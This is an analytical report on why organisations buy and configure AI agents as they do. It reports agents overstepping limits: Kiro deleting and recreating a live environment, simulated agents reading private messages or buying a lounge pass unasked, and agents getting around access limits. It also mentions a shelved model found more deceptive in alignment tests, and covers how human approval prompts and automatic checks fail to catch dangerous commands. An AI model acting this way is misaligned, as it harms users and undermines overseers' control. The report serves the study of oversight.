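Amazon's October 2026 memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and complexity. But it also says that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about, and that engineers and managers may use them with care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, notes that the memo tells managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and check whether the heaviest also deliver more. The memo also asks engineers to say when AI doesn't help their work. This is a sensible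 way to use an imperfect measure, but the correlation Terkowitz reports is with productivity and delivery, so a manager could follow the advice without learning anything about incidents.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service that lets customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, track their spending went down in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

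Amazon disputes much of this. It says the cause was user error, a misconfigured access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

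In both accounts, the engineer's access was broad enough for a mistake to take down a live service, which is the point most relevant to buyers. Amazon called this a problem of access, not autonomy. But broad permissions are one of the main things that make an agent risky, so the case is still relevant even if a person with the same access could have done the same damage.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

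A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards as one of the contributing factors. The reference to AI later disappeared from the document, according to CNBC's reporting in Fortune (2026). Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, after an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also says none involved AI-written code, and denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

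None of these accounts shows that the usage target caused the outage. The Financial Times mentioned the target when reporting employees' doubts about the company's push for AI, but nobody has shown that the engineer used Kiro to meet it, or that it affected the engineer's permissions. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to play down the agent's part, and the employees who spoke anonymously may have had grievances about the push. The case is good evidence that a highly skilled technical organisation can give an agent too much access, but only weak evidence of the reasons.

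Amazon responded to the December outage by adding safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems. It owned the agent, the damaged service and the customer relationship, so it had a strong incentive to fix the problem. When an agent's supplier, buyer and victims are different organisations, that incentive is weaker.

### Why suppliers release products early

Anderson's 2001 paper, which applied the lemons model to security, also explained why software companies release insecure products. In many software markets, switching is expensive and a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so the first supplier to win a large share may keep it for years. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for these companies to ship now and leave the security problems to a later version.

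Suppose an agent will earn its supplier $10 million, and a three-month delay to improve containment would lose 30% of those earnings to a rival. The delay would cost the supplier $3 million, so it is worthwhile for the supplier only if better containment saves it more than that in claims, repairs and lost customers. Savings to buyers affect the supplier's decision only if buyers notice them and will pay for them.

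This applies best to office agents. A company that has connected one to its email, accounts and customer records, and trained its staff to use it, will be reluctant to replace it. A developer can often try a different coding agent the same day, so its supplier has less to gain from being first and more to lose from an incident.

Some of the harm falls on people who took no part in the purchase. An email agent that leaks a contract harms the client named in it, and a hijacked agent can send malware to everyone in the address book. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop that computer from attacking somebody else's.

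When part of the damage from an agent falls on others, even a well-informed and well-run buyer can make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Suppose each incident causes a $20,000 loss, of which $16,000 falls on the buyer's customers, who cannot recover it. The buyer then loses only $4,000 per incident.

| Net value per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| To the buyer | $18 − $2 = $16 | $16 − $0.20 = $15.80 |
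| To everyone together | $18 − $10 = $8 | $16 − $1 = $15 |

The buyer now prefers A, although B is still better once customers' losses are counted. The buyer switches to A when it bears less than about 22% of the loss. The department head's threshold is the same because both are making the same comparison. The two shares multiply, so if the company bears half of the total loss and charges the department 40% of that half, the department bears only 20% of the total and will choose A.

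### Contracts and insurance

Barry argues that when an incident happens, the supplier loses a contract, while the customer loses data, faces regulators and spends months finding out what the agent touched. Ordinary software contracts also leave much of the loss with the customer. They usually exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and often cap the supplier's remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this cap in their standard business terms. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap or a warranty, but small ones usually accept the standard terms.

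Suppose the company using Agent A pays $60,000 a year for it. The agent causes $260,000 of losses a year, but the supplier would owe at most $60,000, and only if it were legally at fault. Containment as good as Agent B's would prevent $234,000 of those losses. If that containment cost the supplier $100,000 a year, it would prevent far more in losses than it cost, but it would save the supplier at most $60,000 in claims from this customer.

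A cap doesn't necessarily lead to a bad purchase, because the buyer bears the losses that the supplier avoids. A buyer who knew the incident rates would pay up to $182,000 a year more for B than for A, which would easily pay for the containment. So a cap does the most harm when the buyer can't tell A from B, or when the manager who signs the contract isn't held responsible for incidents. The cap also does nothing for the buyer's customers, who never agreed to it.

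Anderson's paper gives an example of how much it can matter who bears a loss. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison supports the idea that whoever can prevent a loss should pay for it.

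Insurance can weaken a buyer's reasons for caution. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that homeowners with fire insurance have too little incentive to prevent fires. Similarly, a company has little reason to narrow an agent's permissions if its insurance covers the agent's mistakes and the premium doesn't depend on those permissions.

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm from general liability policies. Many agent incidents, such as deleted files or mistaken payments, would usually come under cyber or professional liability policies, so these exclusions may matter less to buyers of office agents than they appear to. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted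 a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability, covering almost any use of AI. These exclusions show that insurers are worried, but they don't show how many policies include them.

An insurance exclusion leaves the buyer to bear the loss, which should make the buyer more careful if the person choosing the agent knows about it. In a large company, that person may never have seen the policy. An uninsured loss could bankrupt a small company, and the customers it harmed would then get little or no compensation.

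### Pressure in the other direction

Suppliers pay for some of the damage their products cause, and a few advertise the limits they put on their agents. Barry quotes the chief executive of Cleric, whose agent diagnoses faults in computer systems, as saying that read-only access limits the possible damage to zero. Read-only access does prevent the agent from deleting or altering anything, but the claim is too strong, because an agent that can read confidential data may be able to leak it.

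Bad publicity also does suppliers some harm. GeekWire called Amazon's public reply to the Financial Times unusual and pointed, and noted that AWS, Amazon's most profitable division, sells agents to its customers. A supplier can protect its reputation by making the product safer or by disputing the story, and Amazon did both. But concern for reputation puts pressure on a supplier only when people outside the company can learn of an incident and tell which product caused it. Anonymous employees revealed the Kiro outage, and a smaller supplier might never attract that much attention.

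People outside the purchase can sometimes sue the supplier, and a liability cap in a contract they never signed generally doesn't limit their claims. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The complaints concern a chatbot's effects on its users, such as dangerous medical advice, so they are only indirectly relevant to office agents. Courts may find it harder to assign blame when the customer chose the agent's permissions.

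A regulator's investigation can be expensive for a supplier before any finding against it. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This example is limited to two of the best-known AI companies.

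In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, a fault that would make any agent built on it more dangerous.

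The decision is strong evidence against the claim that suppliers always ship as early as they can. OpenAI had a finished model and powerful competitors, but it held the model back because of faults that many customers would not have found in a pilot. Its motives are harder to judge. It already faced lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, so it could have acted from conscience, self-interest or both. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short.

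Most companies that sell agents build them on somebody else's model, so they benefit when a developer withholds an unsafe model. They still decide what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval, and a safer model does not make them pay for mistakes in those decisions. Kolt doubts that incentives and monitoring will work on AI agents as they do on people, because agents act very quickly and their decisions are hard to interpret. If Kolt is right, the incentives of the people who build, buy and configure agents matter more.

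## Which designs do organisations buy and deploy?

If trials, hidden quality and misplaced incentives favour risky agents, the effect should show up in what organisations buy. The most direct test would use competitive bids, in which several suppliers offer an agent for the same job. A researcher would need to know each agent's permissions, autonomy and containment, how the buyer scored it, and which agent won and why. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

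*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* comes closest to comparing the AI products cities buy with those they reject, but it explains only how cities choose. Even a complete set of bids would leave out suppliers that never bid. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that the US Department of Defense's accounting requirements, contract terms and long technical specifications deter commercial AI firms and so reduce competition. A buyer can end up with a risky agent because nobody offered a safer one.

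The evidence that does exist is indirect, and much of it goes against the hypothesis.

### What organisations run

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main survey results cover 86 agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most figures come from fewer than 86 answers.

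Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had an agent that takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% had one that takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automated checks on the result.

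Many of the teams also limited the damage an agent could do.

| Limit on the agent | Teams, out of 20 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent writes a bug report and a plan, and engineers carry it out |
| Sandbox or simulated environment | 3 | The agent tests code changes in a copy of the system |
| A layer between the agent and live systems | 1 | The agent calls restricted versions of the company's tools |
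| The same access as the agent's user | 1 | The team found that the agent could sometimes get around the limits |

Pan and colleagues relied on the teams' own descriptions and did not audit the systems. But the descriptions are detailed, and they show organisations deliberately giving up capability to get control. Read-only access was the most common limit, although in tests it was among the protections that most reduced the amount of work coding agents completed.

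The teams' biggest problem was getting agents to work correctly and consistently. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance as their hardest challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security, and felt that limits such as read-only access already took care of security. Much of their containment was therefore a by-product of unreliable agents. As agents make fewer visible mistakes, teams will have less reason to keep these limits, even though the worst mistake will do as much damage as before.

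This may also explain why the result differs from what the hypothesis predicts. Pilots reveal frequent faults, and agents left to run freely in 2025 had many. A buyer who cared only about output could have rejected those agents for failing too often, without considering serious incidents.

The earlier figures of 80% for productivity and 12% for risk reduction come from 66 respondents to this survey. The 12% are teams that wanted an agent to reduce some risk in their business. A team that only wanted to save time could still have contained its agent tightly, so the figures are better evidence of how teams judge success than of how tightly they contain agents. Interviewed teams commonly compared how long a job took with and without the agent, while a reduction in risk takes much longer to measure.

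A limit of ten steps doesn't make an agent safe either. The full-access email agent at the start of this reference took ten steps per task and still lost £14 on each. What an agent can access matters at least as much as how many steps it takes. Of the surveyed agents whose data sources were reported, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

### Survivors, suppliers and old models

The main results leave out agents that never reached a pilot and those that organisations had already withdrawn. These omissions could distort the results considerably. Suppose organisations had chosen 100 tightly limited agents and 100 free-running ones, then withdrawn a third of the limited agents and two thirds of the free-running ones before the survey. About 67% of the agents still running would be limited, close to the survey's 68%, even though organisations had shown no preference when they chose.

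Pan and colleagues also found that research prototypes take considerably more steps than deployed agents. They think teams experiment with autonomy and then cut it back. The same pattern would appear if teams abandoned their most autonomous prototypes instead of cutting back their autonomy.

The study is mainly about building agents and gives only indirect evidence about buying them. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that served users at other companies, so customers had evidently accepted some tightly limited designs. But nobody asked those customers what else they had considered. Of the survey respondents who had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but the alternatives were ordinary software or human work, not rival agents.

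The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and companies with something to hide could decline an interview. Pan and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as estimates of how common each design is. The data are also more than a year old. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Opus 4.1, o3 or similar models, and a team with a newer model may well allow more than ten steps.

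The few newer figures are weaker. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, people verified 69% of agents' decisions at large companies, and about half of those companies' agent projects were still pilots or earlier experiments. Verifying a decision could mean approving it before the agent acts or checking it afterwards, and only approval beforehand can prevent an irreversible mistake.

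*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in one software organisation. On one questionnaire, 32 of 33 people said their agent could edit files, run commands or submit changes for review. Of the ten people who answered another, one said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act, and four were unsure. Ten answers are too few for an estimate, but if four of the ten don't know whether their agent needs approval, user surveys may be a poor way to measure autonomy.

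### Fewer plans to remove human approval

VentureBeat asked whether agents may change live systems, for example by releasing new code, after passing automated checks but without a person's approval. According to Plumb, the share of agent-deploying organisations that already allowed this, or were working towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

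| Position in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 27% | 32% |
| Working towards it within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 35% | 42% |
| Do not deploy autonomous agents | 16% | – |
| Unsure | 2% | about 2% |

The organisations that already allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk, which is compatible with a careful design. Plumb doesn't divide July's 75% into organisations that allowed such changes and those that planned to, so the fall may mostly reflect abandoned plans.

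Only about 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% could be off by nine points in either direction even with random sampling. The sampling wasn't random, because respondents chose to take part. Each month also had a separate group of respondents.

The shift towards caution between July and August may be partly due to who answered the surveys. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and it is unlikely that so many organisations adopted them in a single month. The August group also included more people with the final say on AI purchases, 53% compared with 44% in July. That difference does not explain the shift, because the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%.

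In both months, people with the final say on purchases were more willing than respondents as a whole to do without human approval. This fits the idea that people who choose an agent think less about incidents than the people who handle them. However, these buyers may just know more about their organisation's plans, or work at companies with better automated checks.

VentureBeat didn't establish why organisations became more cautious, if they did. One plausible reason is that some features had recently failed after passing testing. In August, 30% of respondents said human review would be the reliability investment that grew most over the next year. Another 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, down from 16% in July. These organisations seem more inclined to add a reviewer than to test whether an agent would refuse a harmful action. A reviewer reduces an agent's autonomy but doesn't narrow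 its permissions, so a company could keep human approval for every release and still give its agents far too much access.

### What buyers claim to want

Surveys usually find security among buyers' top concerns, but the companies that publish them often sell security products. Okta, for example, sells software that controls who and what can log in to a company's systems. For its *Survey* (2026), a research firm questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Of these, 80% were concerned about agents with too much access, and 98% said they would consider controls on agents when renewing important software.

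The 98% is made up of 17% of respondents for whom controls would be a significant requirement, 59% for whom they would have a strong positive influence, and 22% for whom the influence would be moderate. Only a requirement can rule out a product by itself. Among the other 81%, a supplier with weak controls could still win by offering more output or a lower price. The respondents worked in IT and security, the departments most likely to be blamed for an incident, so a survey of sales directors might give different results.

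Jitterbit, which sells automation and integration software, reported similar results in *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026). In the announcement, which gives no sample size, 47% of respondents called accountability, meaning security, audit trails and guardrails, the most important factor in evaluating new AI tools. Jitterbit also claims that 95% of enterprises are waiting to expand their use of AI because of security concerns. That claim conflicts with its report that the average company has 28 agents and expects 40 within a year, a 43% increase.

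Organisations with less to sell have found the same concern. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, names security as the leading barrier to getting value from AI in its *Tech Talent Report* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a May survey of users of the programming question-and-answer site, 44% strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents at work, down from 56% in the site's survey the year before. Concern about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%. Engineering managers were less concerned about both than software architects were. If managers have more influence over purchases, architects' concerns may affect those purchases less than the overall figures suggest.

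Older surveys about software in general found security and usefulness almost equally important to buyers. In Gartner's *Why Security Is a Priority for Software Buyers in 2024*, 52% of buyers named productivity as a trigger for buying software and 47% named security. The software marketplace Capterra put security at 50% as a factor in purchases, functionality at 49% and price at 38%. Neither result shows which one buyers would choose if they couldn't have both.

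### What people choose when security competes with something else

Survey respondents can ask for more security without giving anything up, so experiments that make people choose are more informative. However, none has had business buyers choose between an agent that does more work and one that can do less damage.

*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), by Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, three researchers at the software company SAP, is the closest study. The researchers first asked 22 software professionals to rank what matters in an agent, and human control came top. 86% wanted to be able to intervene, override the agent or switch it off. The researchers then showed 107 people who used AI at work pairs of screens from an imaginary agent that plans how to load trucks. Each person chose the screen they preferred from about eleven pairs on average.

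| Feature added to the screen | Change in the chance that people picked it |
|---|---|
| Detailed reasoning, next steps and data sources | +38 points |
| Warning when the agent has low confidence | +22 points |
| Button to stop or pause the agent | +5 points |

People who think about agents in the abstract want to be able to stop them, but a stop button had so little effect on which screen people picked that it could be chance. A display of what the agent was doing influenced their choice much more. This suggests that a supplier can make an agent feel controllable by showing its reasoning, without adding any technical limit. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups were different people and picking a screen isn't the same as buying a product. The experiment also left out the control that the first group wanted most, a person's confirmation before critical decisions.

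George Mason University's *The Cybercriminals Are Winning. Why Don’t Consumers Care?* (2022) describes a survey of 580 people about mobile apps, which concluded that people would rather pay for extra features than for extra security. If buyers of agents have the same preference, suppliers will invest in features.

But people will pay for some protections. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices between imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price, in whether staff could read conversations, in whether the company trained models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. The value of a feature in dollars is

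effect of the feature on people's choices ÷ effect of one dollar on people's choices

By this measure, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than for any other protection in the experiment. They would pay more when the task was sensitive. The participants didn't actually pay, so the real figure may be lower. Zou, who works at the company Profound, also found that whether people took steps to protect their privacy depended more on what they knew than on how worried they were.

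*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real payments. Its 610 participants could use an AI assistant that earned them more in a shopping task but might leak their data to a seller, who would then offer them a worse deal. They then bid for a label that would reveal whether a future AI system had a data security problem, and on average they bid more than the label was worth to them financially. This is good news for suppliers of well-contained agents, provided that buyers trust the proof of containment. However, the label in the experiment was always right, which no real certificate can guarantee, and participants had just done a task in which their data could leak.

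Together, these experiments suggest that people will pay to avoid a harm they can picture, such as a stranger reading their messages. Containment is harder to picture, and its benefit to a buyer depends on an incident that may never happen.

### Could procurement be too cautious?

The opposite hypothesis is that security reviews delay or block agents that would do more good than harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave this some support in a January 2026 announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, where it wrote that security challenges "hinder adoption today". Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, cites this as a finding about US government agencies, but the announcement is about adoption in general.

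The statement also came before the evidence. In its formal notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked the public how far security problems were creating barriers to wider use. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report that commenters widely agreed that security problems were doing so. People who answer a government notice about security probably care about it more than most, so their agreement shows that the barrier exists but not how large it is.

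Mahmood argues that many federal agencies could get enormous value from agents but fail to deploy them, partly because of a "risk-averse culture". Mahmood also considers the security concerns legitimate and proposes stronger standards to speed up adoption. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, lists the main concerns about federal use as manipulation by adversaries, failures that spread through connected systems, and a lack of accountability. These problems may justify an agency's decision to delay deployment.

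Whether a security review is too cautious depends on what it changes, which a department can't judge from the delay alone. The company that gives its agent 500 tasks a week gains $208,000 a year from Agent A and $390,000 from Agent B. Suppose a three-month review leads it to use B instead of A. The company loses $52,000 while it waits, then gains an extra $182,000 a year, so the review pays for itself about three and a half months after it ends. If the company had already chosen B, the same review would cost $97,500 and achieve nothing.

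Uncertainty can also make people too cautious. In the experiment by Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. When participants knew the exact chance, the threat of a leak deterred no more of them than an ordinary surcharge with the same odds, and about half used the assistant. When they knew only the range, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more people. Buyers of agents almost never know the chance of an incident, so some probably reject agents that would be worth having. Better information would then help suppliers of good agents sell more and steer buyers away from bad ones.

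Caution in formal purchasing can increase risk elsewhere. Jitterbit claims that nearly half of companies' AI use happens on personal accounts that the IT department doesn't manage. The figure comes from a seller, but the behaviour is understandable, since an employee who waits six months for an approved agent may install a free one. An organisation can therefore reject a product in review and still end up with an agent whose permissions nobody has checked.

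Procurement could be too cautious and still favour risky agents. Security review often sets a minimum standard, and the department then chooses whichever approved product does the most work. A high standard excludes some useful agents. But among the agents that pass, extra containment doesn't help the supplier win the sale, and any loss of output it causes counts against the product. Okta's results fit this pattern fairly well, since few respondents treated controls as a requirement and most treated them as one advantage among several.

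Observers disagree about which error is more common. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them. CNAS's *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST from another think tank, predicts that without mature security frameworks, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach. Both could happen in the same economy because different kinds of buyer face different pressures.

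### Large firms, small firms, governments and individuals

Large firms have the most people to check an agent. In Gartner's 2024 survey, security was a trigger for buying software at 60% of large enterprises, compared with 47% of buyers overall. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), carried out between August and December 2025, 70% of large British businesses and 57% of medium-sized ones had a formal cyber security strategy, and smaller ones were less likely to have one (Business Chief, *Cyber Breaches Survey*).

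Only 15% of British businesses formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% look further along the supply chain. These survey figures cover suppliers of every kind, so businesses might examine AI agents more closely than other purchases. Still, most do not seem to have a routine review that would catch a badly contained agent.

Nearly a third of the smallest businesses consider cyber security a low priority. Their owners bear any losses, which should make them careful, but these firms often have nobody who could test a sandbox or limit what a credential gives access to. They fit the description of the ignorant buyer, while a department head in a large company is more likely to be an indifferent buyer. A small firm's risk may depend mostly on the supplier's default settings.

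It is harder to tell which designs governments favour. The claim that they are too slow is based mainly on the views of policy organisations, and defence suppliers complain more about paperwork than about containment. A long proposal process can keep out a well-contained product as easily as a dangerous one. City governments adopt some AI tools without formally buying them, so a public body with strict contract rules can still be lax about free software.

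Individuals seem to want an agent that does most of the work and leaves them the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from booking travel to adjusting a budget. People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money. Worry about privacy had no separate effect after accounting for the other factors. People were most willing to hand over travel and communication. An agent that handles someone's communication can easily have all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

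## How much freedom do users give agents after purchase?

People may want the final decision over what an agent does and still give it up within weeks of getting it. If a company buys a coding agent that asks before every command, the asking is usually only a default setting. Employees can usually turn the questions off, entirely or for certain commands, or click "yes" without reading. The contract and the pilot's results would look the same whether or not employees do this.

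### Settings

The best data on this come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can see how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

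Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but stepping in comes too late if the agent has already deleted files, and most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

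The increase in automatic approval doesn't prove that people come to trust the agent. A new user who wanted fewer approval requests had to find the setting first, and people who never trusted the agent probably didn't stay for 750 sessions.

Anthropic also looked at about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably lower. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), although a complex task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake.

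By August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The earlier figures counted every session without manual approval, however it started, so the 25% doesn't show that users had become more cautious since February.

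Two employees can give the same agent very different amounts of freedom. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asking how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2%. If a company buys one agent for 200 developers, they will therefore probably use it at many levels of autonomy, and the people who ran the pilot may not have been typical.

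The supplier can change the settings too. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started by default in a mode where an automatic check replaces most permission prompts. Customers who had set their own default kept it, and the new mode was optional for large enterprises at first. But a small company that chose Claude Code in July because it asked before acting could have had an agent that asked much less often by September, without buying anything new.

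### Approval fatigue

When a program asks for permission too often, people stop reading the requests, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 107 respondents answered questions about permissions and could choose several answers.

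| What practitioners say they do with permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to admit carelessness. However, 77% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. Users might therefore check requests more carefully if an agent asked only about serious actions rather than about everything.

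Many developers who review code carefully still approve their agents' actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. A developer can check every line of the finished code and still miss that the agent read a password file, because reading a file leaves no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

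Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey questioned volunteers at a single point in time, and the two groups may differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives companies little reason to expect that a training course about incidents will make their staff read every prompt.

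### What prompts catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite from an earlier report. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Testing whether users notice dangerous requests requires deliberately planting some.

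Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that fall may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later group. An automatic check caught 89% of the same commands.

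Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. But the results reflect badly on the prompts that had been Anthropic's default. The testers worked in a test environment on projects that weren't their own, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. Even if real users were three times as alert, though, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

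The drafting agent's risk of £0.20 per task, given at the start of this reference, was based on an employee catching nine in ten serious errors. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment instead. Those rates are for planted commands, but here they are applied to an email agent's mistakes, which are probably harder to spot.

| Email agent | Serious errors caught | Loss per incident | Risk per task |
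|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no check | 0% | £200,000 | £20.00 |
| Full access, a person approves every action | 13.6% | £200,000 | £17.28 |
| Full access, automatic check | 89% | £200,000 | £2.20 |
| Drafts only, inattentive employee | 13.6% | £20,000 | £1.73 |
| Drafts only, careful employee | 90% | £20,000 | £0.20 |

Permission prompts barely improve the full-access agent if people approve them as the testers did. The drafting agent is still much safer, even with an inattentive employee, because it can't delete anything. But it then loses most of the advantage that human approval was supposed to provide.

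Approval prompts work better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions.

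This is far better than 13.6%, and the shorter session can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved, while a developer often sees only a line of code. More than a third of the requests were also out of bounds, so participants had good reason to keep reading, whereas in normal use a bad request might come after hundreds of good ones.

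Another group in the experiment set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of its unwanted actions. Yet their ratings of their own control did not reliably differ from the other groups'. Asking employees in a pilot whether they feel in control may therefore be a poor way to measure how much control they have.

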